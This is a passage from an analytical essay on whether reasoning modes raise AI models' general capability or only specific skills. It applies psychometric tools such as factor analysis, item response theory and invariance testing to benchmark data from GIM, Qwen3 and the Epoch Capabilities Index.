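Scores do not depend only on pretraining, since models whose base models have the same perplexity still score differently. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to fit a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (52%, with a 95% interval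 of 35% to 75%) would have remained without any improvement in perplexity.

Better reasoning training is an obvious possible explanation for that half, but not the only one. The release date is a proxy for everything developers changed over those 18 months, including how closely they trained for the tasks in the index. All 19 models reason, so the analysis also can't show how much worse they would perform with reasoning off.

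### Reasoning as extra time

A person taking a timed test might answer 30 of 40 easy questions in twenty minutes and leave the rest blank. With thirty minutes, she might answer all 40, raising her score from 75% to 100% without getting any better at the questions. Raising a model's thinking level seems to increase its score in much the same way.

Psychologists can separate speed from ability by recording how long people take as well as whether they are right. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used model that the psychometrician Wim van der Linden published in 2007:

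log(time) = time intensity − sensitivity × speed + error

Time intensity is how long the question typically takes, on a logarithmic scale. Speed is a property of the person, and sensitivity is how strongly differences in speed affect the time spent on that question. With natural logarithms and a sensitivity of 1, someone whose speed is 0.69 above average will finish in half the usual time. Researchers usually combine this response-time model with an item response model, which estimates ability from right and wrong answers. If two people answer the same questions correctly but one takes twice as long, they differ in estimated speed but not in estimated ability.

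The model assumes that each person works at one speed throughout the test. It doesn't show what someone would have scored by working more slowly. Researchers can learn that only by testing people under different time limits. They can do this easily with AI models by changing the thinking level.

Response times are a poor guide to how an AI model works because they depend heavily on hardware and network delays. Jo and Wilson propose measuring reasoning tokens or computation instead, with a separate term for the effects of the equipment. Their version replaces speed with "deliberation propensity", a model's tendency to spend computation on a task. If two models are equally accurate but one uses 2,000 tokens per question and the other 20,000, they differ in this propensity. Jo and Wilson's experiments concern a different problem, the effect of rewording a question, so the adapted model is still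 only a proposal.

It also needs an addition before it can test whether extra time explains the gains from reasoning. The amount of working has to affect the chance of a right answer. A simple version is:

log-odds of a right answer = a × (ability − difficulty) + c × log(tokens)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. As before, a measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers, while c measures how much more working helps on the question. If reasoning raises general ability, the gain should be largest on the questions with the highest a. If it only provides extra time, the gain depends on c, regardless of a.

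The comparison with a timed test has its limits. Someone who runs out of time could usually have answered any one of the remaining questions if she had started with it. But a model that has to answer immediately may be unable to do a long calculation at all. Bachmann and colleagues note that writing more tokens gives a model more computation and allows more complex procedures. For problems that need long calculations, reasoning is more like being allowed pencil and paper than being given extra time.

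Reasoning models may also use the time differently. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) studied the numbers that represent a model's internal state at each token. These numbers trace a path as the model writes. The researchers measured how direct the path is by dividing the straight-line distance from start to finish by the path's length. Longer paths are less direct for mechanical reasons, and models write more on harder problems, so the researchers adjusted for the amount of text.

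They then asked whether the adjusted paths became more direct as problems became harder. They compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training, on 500 problems of each of three kinds. In Boolean satisfiability problems, the task is to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The table gives the median correlation between difficulty and directness.

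| Kind of problem | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

After adjusting for length, the two groups still differed clearly in programming, weakly in mathematics and hardly at all in satisfiability. If reasoning models merely did the same thing for longer, the adjustment should have removed these differences, so extra time is unlikely to be the whole explanation for programming. A change that is large on one kind of problem and nearly absent on another also looks more like a set of particular skills than a general improvement.

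This evidence is indirect, because reasoning that takes a more direct path isn't necessarily better. Five of the six reasoning models were trained by distillation and only one by reinforcement learning. Distillation seems better than reinforcement learning at extending a model's range, so the results may not hold for models trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

### Training on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain

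Problems whose answers a program can check suit both reasoning training and benchmarks, so a developer can raise benchmark scores faster than ability on other kinds of problems, even without training on the test questions.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites Huan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other fields better than training on worked examples did. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that the transfer was uneven and that models needed more training data to improve on rarer tasks. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the reasoning that models learn from such training helps much less with general question answering than with problems whose answers a program can check. So the training teaches more than mathematics, but it helps most with the kinds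 of problem it uses.

The choice of benchmarks has also changed. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. Developers tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it. After 2023, the three companies adopted many new tests of mathematics, programming and answering questions about images, but none of reading comprehension or everyday reasoning. Published scores have thus come to depend more on mathematics and programming, where writing out the steps often helps.

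Saturation also makes it harder to judge whether gains are concentrated in certain kinds of tests. A model that scores 95% on a reading test with reasoning off can gain at most five points with reasoning on. A small gain on an old reading test may therefore mean only that the test was too easy, and a harder one might show a larger gain.

Deveci and Ataman also raise the possibility that models scored well on older benchmarks because the questions were in their training data. They note that scores often drop on new benchmarks, which could be because the older ones were contaminated or because the new ones are harder. Contamination can explain some of the gains between generations of models. It is a poorer explanation of the gain from turning reasoning on, because a model that has memorized an answer can often give it without any working. Contamination would then raise the score with reasoning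 off and make the gain from reasoning look smaller. It could have the opposite effect if the model has memorized a method that it can use only by writing out the steps.

### Ability that could not be used before

A common reply to all three explanations is that people benefit in practice when they can use an ability they couldn't use before, whatever its source. How much they benefit depends on whether they can check the model's answers. In 128 attempts, the base model that solves a hard problem 2% of the time will produce two or three right answers on average and about 125 wrong ones. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can pick out the right ones, so the base model was already useful to her, though it took 128 times as much computation as one attempt. Someone who wants legal advice usually has no such test, and an answer he picks at random will still be right only 2% of the time.

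For him, training that raised the success rate to 60% would turn a useless model into a useful one, even if the base model could already have produced every right answer. Yue and colleagues accept the distinction, since they use pass@k to study the limits of what a model can do, not its practical usefulness. The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the gains are general, because a gain can be useful without being general.

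Greater reliability is most useful on tasks where users cannot easily check the answers. It is also hardest to show that reasoning training improves reliability on those tasks, because the training and most of the experiments described here depend on answers that a program can check.

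## The case that the question does not carry over from people to models

The general view and the strategy view both assume that a general factor is meaningful for AI models. Benchmark scores correlate strongly enough to yield one, but it may reflect little more than how large the models are or which benchmarks researchers chose. If so, it could be a mistake to ask whether reasoning raises a model's general ability.

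### Size as a rival explanation

Larger models do better on almost every benchmark, so a factor analysis of models that differ greatly in size will find a general factor even if the models have nothing else in common. Human intelligence research does not have this problem, because no design parameter predicts most of a person's test scores.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this using 4,395 open models and 19 tests from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles about topics such as sarcasm, dates and the positions of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. The logarithm of the parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concluded that the general factor Ilić and Gignac had found is best explained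 as a proxy for model size.

He proposed an alternative, the structured capabilities model, in which size influences several capabilities and the capabilities influence the scores:

capability = weight × log(parameters) + remainder

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error

The transformation is the logarithm of (score − chance) / (1 − score), where "chance" is the score expected from blind guessing. On a four-option test, for example, a score of 62.5% is halfway between guessing and perfection, so it becomes zero. In this analysis the dominant factor disappeared, and two factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. A third accounted for 14%. It mattered mostly for puzzles that require keeping track of several steps, and mainly the largest models scored highly on it.

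Kearns's other results suggest that transforming the scores, rather than controlling for size, split the dominant factor. When he transformed the scores but left size out, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. When he controlled for size, the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. If the tests had nothing in common except size, it should have fallen to about zero.

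Some of the remaining correlation may come from training data, which a parameter count ignores. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that benchmarks might collectively measure just a combination of model size and the amount of training data. Even if they did, general capability could still be real, just as a car's power is real even though engine size largely determines it.

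If the models in a sample differ mainly in size, a test's loading mostly shows how strongly its scores depend on size. Turning reasoning on adds no parameters, so in such a sample there is no obvious reason for gains from reasoning to be proportional to the loadings. Proportional gains are therefore a demanding prediction for the general view, and would be more informative if they occurred.

### Thousands of models from a few ancestors

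Factor analysis usually treats test takers as independent draws from a population. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has defined the population of language models, and that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from very few pretrained models. Kearns notes that developers may also release only the models that did well in internal tests. The models in use also change quickly.

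In an extreme case, every model in a sample would be a close copy of one of two ancestors, one of which is better at everything. The tests would correlate almost perfectly and give a very strong general factor, although there would really be only two test takers.

Real samples are better than that, but they contain less information than their size implies. The leaderboard Kearns used lists 64 architectures. If each were a family of about 69 models whose scores correlated at 0.8, the standard correction for clustered samples would reduce his 4,395 models to the equivalent of about 80 independent ones. The 0.8 is an assumption, but any high correlation would have a similar effect.

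Shared ancestry is unlikely to explain all of the strong positive correlations, because they appear in samples with very different compositions. The number of factors and their loadings are less certain, since Burnell and colleagues needed three factors and Haznitrama and colleagues needed only one.

Shared ancestry also can't create the gain from turning reasoning on, because that gain is measured within a single model. Shared ancestry can only make the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten related models show the same pattern of gains, they may provide little more evidence than one or two unrelated models.

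### A general factor without a common cause

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, distinguish a factor that causes scores from one that only summarizes them. Their example of the first is the temperature of a room where someone reads several cheap thermometers every day for a month. The readings rise and fall together because the temperature affects all of them, and a factor analysis would recover it. Their example of the second is an economic index, which summarizes numbers that tend to move together but doesn't cause any of them.

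Correlations alone cannot show which kind of factor g is. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a model from ecology. In a healthy lake, clean water, plants and animals may support one another. Lakes that are good in one respect will then tend to be good in others, even though no single quantity makes a lake good. Mental abilities might also support one another as they develop, an idea known as mutualism. There is some evidence for this in people. A growing vocabulary improves matrix reasoning, for example, and the reverse is also true, according to *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*

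In the mutualism model, each ability grows as follows:

growth of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ(Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ)xᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and aᵢ controls how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the ceiling it would reach without help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends at its own ceiling plus the help it receives.

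Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. They drew every ceiling independently, so a person's ceiling for one ability did not predict their ceilings for the others, and set every M to 0.05. By the formula above, a person whose ceiling for one ability is a point higher ends up 1.14 points higher on that ability and 0.19 points higher on each of the other fifteen. Together, these small effects produced correlations between abilities close to 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data well, although the simulation contained no general ability.

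A one-factor model with equal loadings implies the same correlations, so factor analysis of such scores could not distinguish the two explanations. Under mutualism, an ability may also have a high loading either because it helps many others or because many others help it. If mathematics has a high loading for the second reason, improving a model's mathematics need not improve anything else.

Gignac, who later studied AI models with Ilić, reasoned that if abilities come to correlate by supporting one another, as mutualism holds, the general factor should become stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor strengthened only slightly up to about age ten, and much or all of the change seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests. This is weaker evidence against mutualism than it appears, because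 the 2006 simulations had already shown that the factor stabilizes very early when mutual support is slightly stronger. The theory therefore seems hard to refute with correlations.

It is also unclear whether AI models' abilities support one another during training as children's may during development. But the objection doesn't depend on this mechanism. An older theory holds that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of basic processes. This is plausible for benchmarks, since nearly all of them require a model to understand a question, follow instructions and format its answer correctly.

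Although these theories predict similar correlations, they can predict different experimental results. If a common cause produced the correlations in the simulation, raising it would raise all sixteen abilities equally. Under mutualism, raising the ceiling of one ability would improve that ability six times as much as any other, and the others would improve only after further growth. Turning reasoning on doesn't change a model's weights, so its abilities can't develop together. Mutualism therefore predicts that any improvement should be limited to tasks on which reasoning helps directly. Proportional gains on every kind of task would favor a common cause but not prove it, because reasoning might help directly with all of them.

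### Generality without a trait

Some researchers would keep the idea of generality but give up the underlying trait. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a model's generality as its expected performance across a stated range of tasks. In their thought experiment, three engineers design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimizes performance across all three sports and succeeds. Another prepares the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" but cannot find one that meets the conflicting demands of the three sports.

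The definition is clear and doesn't require a general factor. But expected performance is an average, so, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it can rise because of one sport alone. Dhar and colleagues also measure how success changes with difficulty, because an average can hide whether a system fails on easy tasks or only on hard ones. That helps to compare robots, but we still need the pattern of gains across tasks to tell whether a gain was confined to handball.

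*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects true generality even as a goal. It cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no learning algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem is correct, but it covers all possible problems, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn. Benchmarks cover a tiny and highly structured subset of these problems, where one model can be better than another at everything.

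### Tests made for people

Sühr and colleagues argue that an IQ test may produce a score for a language model without measuring intelligence, just as a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm might show a number that is not a pulse. Psychologists choose and calibrate a test's questions using a particular human population, so the score has its usual meaning only for that population until someone shows otherwise.

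A plausible score on a personality test can be misleading. On many of these tests, people rate statements from 1 to 5, and the scoring is reversed for some of them. If a model answers 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", the second answer counts as 2 and the average is 3. Human averages are also often close to 3, so a model that gives the same answer to every statement can appear to have a normal human personality.

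Errors are a further difference. Classical test theory, the basis for simply averaging right answers, assumes that a score is a person's true score plus random error, which tends to cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson argue that models' errors are often systematic. Their version is:

score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

If a benchmark uses one awkward format throughout, adding questions will not remove the format's effect. The formula also doesn't determine how to classify the gain from a higher thinking level. Jo and Wilson list inference-time strategies among the things that affect a model's behavior, so an analyst could count the gain as a change in the true score or as an effect of the settings.

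These are good reasons not to call a model as intelligent as a person with the same test score. They matter less when researchers compare one model with another, or a model with itself. But Sühr and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks measure the same thing in every model. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Further training on law could therefore raise a model's overall score considerably, and they think it absurd to call this a rise in general intelligence.

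This example is a reason to check how gains are distributed. Training on law would raise scores on legal questions by more than a general factor predicts, and a test of measurement invariance could detect that. The objection therefore shows that we should not take a total score at face value, but it does not undermine the methods of Flynn effect research.

Comparing models with people can still be reasonable for some purposes. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence can currently be assessed meaningfully only on tasks relevant to humans. He accepted that human intelligence is highly specialized. On that view, using a human standard means choosing which abilities matter, and it doesn't require models to have the same internal traits as people.

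### A scale without a natural unit

Capability, unlike temperature, has no unit that means the same amount everywhere on the scale, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues. METR measures a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If these figures were literal amounts of capability, that one update would have added more than all previous progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little more than one doubling.

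The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this absurdity, but its units depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the order of the models is still fairly secure, but the scores determine little else, and one can stretch or compress the distances between models almost arbitrarily.

The choice of scale affects any test of whether gains follow the loadings. Suppose a model scores 50% on one benchmark and 90% on another, and both are equally steep. If its capability rises enough to add one unit of log-odds to each score, the scores become 73% and 96%. The gains are equal in log-odds, but they are 23 and 6 percentage points, so the improvement looks concentrated on the first benchmark. Researchers therefore need to choose the scale before they see the gains, and preferably check that another reasonable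 scale gives the same answer.

Some patterns do not depend on how benchmark scores are scaled. Suppose a small model with reasoning on beats a large model with reasoning off at mathematics but loses to it at recalling facts. Stretching either scale cannot reverse these results. If a higher capability score means better expected performance on every benchmark, a single score cannot explain both results, so unless they are due to chance, at least two dimensions are needed.

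Benchmarks create a second difficulty because researchers design them to separate the models available at the time. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies this point to the apparent acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step problems appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models. On average, benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's task collection changes in a similar way, since the easiest quarter is mainly very short actions and most of the other tasks are longer projects. METR's measure began to rise faster at about the point where the best models moved beyond the short actions.

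Longer tasks can magnify a steady improvement, because a small gain in reliability on each step compounds over many steps. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon may therefore have accelerated together because both began to rely on multi-step problems at around the same time. That would also explain why WeirdML, a single benchmark that did not shift toward such problems, showed no acceleration.

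The explanation is plausible but unproven. The index's formula allows some benchmarks to be steeper than others, so steeper benchmarks would not necessarily produce a false acceleration. The larger risk is that the new benchmarks measure a different mix of abilities, which would give more weight in the index to whatever reasoning models do best. Because the index and the time horizon could share this distortion, their agreement is weaker evidence of a general rise than agreement between two independent measures would be.

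### From one axis to four

The same kind of crossing described above appears when people and models take the same benchmarks. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single index cannot explain why people score higher than these models on the puzzles but lower on the science questions.

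A version of the capabilities index from 2026 therefore gives each test taker four abilities. Each benchmark loads on all four, and strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. Its developers named the abilities after the benchmarks most closely tied to them: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (completing long tasks), and legacy question answering. They also estimated these abilities for nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. The best models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but ahead of only average people in fluid intelligence. The version with four abilities predicted scores left out of the analysis much better than a version with one.

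The need for more than one axis is more certain than the exact axes. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the analysis initially produced different axes. The developers got consistent axes only after assuming that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

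The crossing between people and models also doesn't show that four axes are needed to compare models with each other. People and models could each have a strong general factor, but with loadings so different that no single factor would fit both groups. But the four-axis version treats each thinking level of a model as a separate test taker, so it could show whether more reasoning moves a model along all four axes or only some of them.

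### What can be asked without g

Economists can ask whether prices rose together without believing that a price index causes anything. If every price rises by 5%, the index describes the change well. If energy prices double and nothing else changes, the index still rises but describes the change poorly. It makes sense to ask in the same way whether the gains in benchmark scores from reasoning follow the pattern that a single index predicts.

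Researchers can ask the question without assuming that each model has a trait called g. Correlated scores don't establish such a trait, because mutualism or overlapping processes could also produce them. The population of AI models is also undefined, so loadings from one sample may not hold for models in general. The differences between people and models are a strong reason not to describe a benchmark gain as a rise in intelligence in the human sense. But researchers can fit an index to a stated set of models and benchmarks, use it to predict the gains, and see where the predictions fail.

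The objections about size and scale limit what a good fit would show. If gains matched the predictions, one number would adequately summarize the effect of reasoning on those benchmarks, whatever produced the gains. If gains did not match the predictions on any reasonable scale, a reasoning model's index would be a poor guide to its performance on individual kinds of task, even if a general factor exists.

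## What an invariance test shows when a model's reasoning is turned up

To check whether one number can describe the gains from reasoning, the natural method is to test measurement invariance between the same models with reasoning off and on. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test. The closest data come from GIM, a Meta benchmark that places models at different thinking levels on one scale, and from several experiments that compare a model with itself. These data suggest that reasoning brings a broad gain plus further gains on particular kinds of question, but none of the studies was designed to separate the two.

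This gap was already known. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) pointed out that factor models assume the same loadings for every language model, an assumption it called "largely unaddressed" in research on these models. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises that researchers may need to establish invariance before comparing scores across models or versions of a model.

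Most related work compares models with people. Sühr and colleagues explain how to test whether a personality questionnaire has the same loadings for both, and *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* looks for exam questions that are unusually easy or hard for chatbots. Thinking levels should be simpler to study because the experimenter sets them, whereas analysts often have to guess which models belong in the same group.

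### Translated benchmarks as a precedent

The closest precedent tests models across languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) had 102 models answer the same 250 mathematical word problems in 11 languages, and 103 models answer 400 academic questions in seven. The models and questions stayed the same while the language varied, as the thinking level would vary in a study of reasoning.

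They fitted a separate item response model for each language. Questions that were hard in one language tended to be hard in another, with an average correlation of about 0.5 on both benchmarks. Discrimination, the counterpart of a loading, was far less stable across languages, with an average correlation of about 0.1. Within a single language, two halves of the model pool gave similar results, so noise is probably not the main reason for the low correlation.

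To find the questions responsible, they chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. The anchors linked each language's scale to the English one, which let them check whether each of the other questions had become harder or easier than the anchors implied. They traced much of the instability to particular questions. The method does not require models to be equally able in both languages, which matters here because a model may well be more able with reasoning on than off.

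Psychologists use anchors in the same way. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) checked whether people who had already seen well-known trick questions found them easier than equally reflective people who had not. The analysis kept the properties of four new questions equal in both groups and let those of the four familiar ones differ. Letting them differ improved the fit (p = 0.025), and two of the familiar questions were clearly easier for people who had seen such questions before. The design is the right one, but the evidence is modest because only 75 of the participants had never seen any of these questions.

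### How GIM measures ability

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes 820 problems that experts wrote for the benchmark. The problems combine several kinds of thinking but need little specialist knowledge. In one, a historian has a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, and ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never took place. Patel and colleagues kept all the problems private until they had tested the models, so the models could not have trained on them.

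Five AI models act as judges and score each answer from 0 to 1, usually against a list of criteria. The analysis converts each score into log-odds, after a slight adjustment that keeps scores of exactly 0 and 1 finite. It then assumes:

log-odds of the score = a × (θ − b) + γ + error

Ability (θ), difficulty (b) and discrimination (a) have the same meanings as in other item response models, and γ is the judge's leniency. Each model at each thinking level counts as a separate test taker, for 53 in total. GPT 5.4, for example, has separate abilities at the low and high levels, but each problem has the same a and b for all test takers.

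Ability is measured in logits, the units of log-odds. From the low to the high thinking level, six models gained between 0.62 and 0.92 logits, with Claude 4.6 Opus gaining the most. The other four models that ran at both levels gained less, from 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Returns also diminish, with GPT 5.4 Pro gaining only 0.01 logits from the high level to the next one up.

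Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, is the only model on the leaderboard with results for reasoning both off and on. With reasoning off, its ability was −0.85, slightly above Gemini 3.1 FL (a much cheaper model) at its low level. With reasoning at the medium level, its ability was +0.17, slightly above Claude 4.6 Opus at its low level. Changing this setting moved the model up twenty places on a leaderboard of 48.

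These figures show that the thinking level matters a great deal, but they don't show what kind of gain it produces. The formula gives each test taker a single ability value, so it treats any improvement as a rise in that value, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

### Gains by category

Patel and colleagues also estimated ability from one category of problems at a time, and these estimates allow a rough test. Suppose more reasoning raises a model's ability by r and also makes a particular problem easier by s, over and above what the rise in ability explains. The log-odds of its score on that problem then increase by a × r + s. The scoring formula weights each problem by its discrimination, which gives:

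gain in category = r + (sum of a × s) / (sum of a²)

The sums are over the problems in the category. If only ability rose, every s is zero and each category should show the same gain, r, even if loadings differ, because the scoring already accounts for them. Unequal gains are therefore a sign that some problems became easier by more than the rise in ability explains, which in the factor model is a change in intercepts.

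The gains were unequal. The table gives the average gains in logits that the paper states for four of its seven categories at both steps:

| Category | Low to medium | Medium to high |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Constraints problems, which test whether a model follows rules about things like format and length, gained least in the first step. If more reasoning made no category harder, the shared rise in ability was therefore at most 0.17 logits. The ten models in that step gained an average of 0.34 logits, based on their leaderboard positions, so at most about half of the gain would be general.

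The same numbers would fit a shared rise of 0.34 if more reasoning had made constraints problems harder. That could happen if a model overlooked a formatting rule during a long chain of thought. But then these problems should have fallen further behind in the second step, when chains of thought grew longer still. Instead, they gained about as much as the others.

The change in the order of gains between the steps also counts against the general view. Spatial problems went from the largest gain to one of the smallest, while logical reasoning went from the middle to the top. A single ability with fixed loadings would give equal gains at each step. The pattern would make more sense if different kinds of problem needed different amounts of reasoning. A little may be enough to picture how some objects fit together, while a long deduction keeps benefiting from more.

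The combined gains from the two steps fit the general view better. From low to high, quantitative reasoning gained about 0.59, logical reasoning 0.57 and spatial problems 0.55, with only constraints clearly lower at 0.38. Three quite different kinds of problem therefore gained almost the same amount overall, and much of the unevenness within each step came from differences in when the gains occurred.

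The gains vary more when the problems are grouped by finer labels. Experts tagged each problem with terms such as "planning" or "chemistry", and the problems under every common tag showed a gain from low to high reasoning. The paper's text and one of its figures give different amounts, with 0.81 in the text and 1.01 in the figure for temporal reasoning, and 0.35 and 0.44 for chemistry. In both, the gains are largest for intuition and temporal reasoning and smallest for web search, geography and the sciences, where they are about half as large or less.

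If reasoning improved only strategy, we would expect almost no gain on recall. But the chemistry problems in GIM don't test recall alone. The average problem belongs to nearly three categories, and a chemistry problem may also require a calculation or a plan. This overlap makes the categories look more alike than the underlying abilities are, so equal gains in GIM are weaker evidence for a general rise than equal gains on purer tests would be.

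The category gains point to a mixed answer. Every category improved, which is hard to explain by a trick that works on one type of problem, but the improvement was uneven in ways that a single ability does not predict.

### Why the category gains are not a formal test

Patel and colleagues estimated each problem's a and b from all 53 test takers together. This calibration assumed invariance, which is what an invariance test is supposed to examine, so part of any special effect of reasoning may have ended up in the problems' loadings.

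An invented example shows how this happens. Problems A and B both have a loading of 1 among models with reasoning off. Three such models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1. Turning reasoning on raises each model's ability by 1 and also makes B easier by another 1, so scores rise by 1 on A and by 2 on B. An analyst takes the abilities from A and fits one line for B to all six test takers. The line's slope, which is B's estimated loading, is 1.27. The analyst therefore attributes 1.27 of B's gain to ability and leaves 0.73 unexplained, when the unexplained part should be 1. The inflated loading makes problems that respond strongly to reasoning look like especially good measures of ability.

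Gjølbye and colleagues provide some support for pooling reasoning models with comparison models. They put both groups on one scale of difficulty and then left out one model at a time. The order of the problems hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.99 in programming, mathematics and satisfiability. However, leaving out one model keeps both groups in the pool, whereas an invariance test would fit the two groups separately and compare the results.

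The category gains also need margins of error. An average GIM category contains 117 problems. If the standard deviation of gains across problems were one logit, the difference between two categories would have a 95% margin of about 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 difference between spatial problems and constraints in the first step. If it were half a logit, the margin would be 0.13, well below that difference. Calculating the actual standard deviation would require the results for individual problems.

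The two steps are also not quite comparable. Ten models ran at both low and medium, but GPT 5.4 Pro has no low level, so it enters only in the second step. It gained just 0.07 there, which pulled down the averages. My sums of the two steps would have been cleaner if I had used the same ten models throughout.

Failed runs may introduce a further bias. At the highest thinking levels, some models returned nothing usable in 8% to 13% of attempts, often because they ran out of time or space. Patel and colleagues treat these attempts as missing, which is fair if the failures are random. But models write far more on harder problems, so they probably fail most often where they would have done badly. Leaving those attempts out would then exaggerate the benefit of more reasoning.

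### Comparing a model with itself

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, provides a cleaner comparison. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, can answer with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, eight times on each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, with the same prompt and grading.

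One result is the share of problems that a model solves in at least half of its attempts. For the smaller model, turning reasoning on raised that share from 20% to 83% on AIME contest problems, but only from 53% to 66% on GPQA-Diamond's four-option science questions. The table converts these changes into log-odds, which makes benchmarks with different starting points easier to compare. The last column gives the larger model's advantage over the smaller one when both have reasoning off.

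| Benchmark | Reasoning on, 8 billion | Reasoning on, 32 billion | Larger model, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| AMC (contest mathematics) | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Reasoning helped about six times as much on AIME as on GPQA-Diamond. That alone would not refute the general view, because AIME might have a much steeper slope, so that any increase in ability has a large effect there. This is unlikely, because the larger model should then also have had its greatest advantage on AIME. The last column shows that it was ahead on science and academic subjects but level with the smaller model on mathematics.

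AIME has only 90 problems, so the figure of 0.1 could be wrong by about half a logit, but the two patterns would still be very different at 0.6. The larger model also differs from the smaller ones in its training. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), the smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger ones by distillation, while the 32-billion-parameter model went through the full course of reasoning training, which may be why its profile is unusual. The single-ability explanation would still fail, because a single ability should account for differences between models whatever their cause.

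Guessing explains little of the contrast. The smaller model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 50.8% to 62.9%, a gain of 0.50 logits, or 0.67 after correcting for the one in four chance of a lucky guess. Differences in how much the models write out do not explain it either. They write out their steps in both modes, and the smaller model used about three times as many tokens on AIME and four times as many on MMLU-Pro with reasoning on.

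Reasoning also changed the kind of mistakes the models made. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem agree. This chance was higher with reasoning turned on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on GPQA-Diamond, for instance, it rose from 65% to 77%. The models fail different problems with reasoning on than with it off, which could distort the comparison, but the increase also appeared in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model had failed at least twice in each mode.

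With reasoning off, the larger model's wrong answers agreed less often than the smaller model's on all five benchmarks. This suggests that the increased agreement with reasoning on is not just a sign of higher ability, as it would be if more capable models naturally settled on the most tempting wrong answer. So turning reasoning on did not make the smaller model behave like the larger one, either in what it got right or in how it went wrong. Both pairs come from one family, though, and other families may differ.

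### Competitive programming and other paired results

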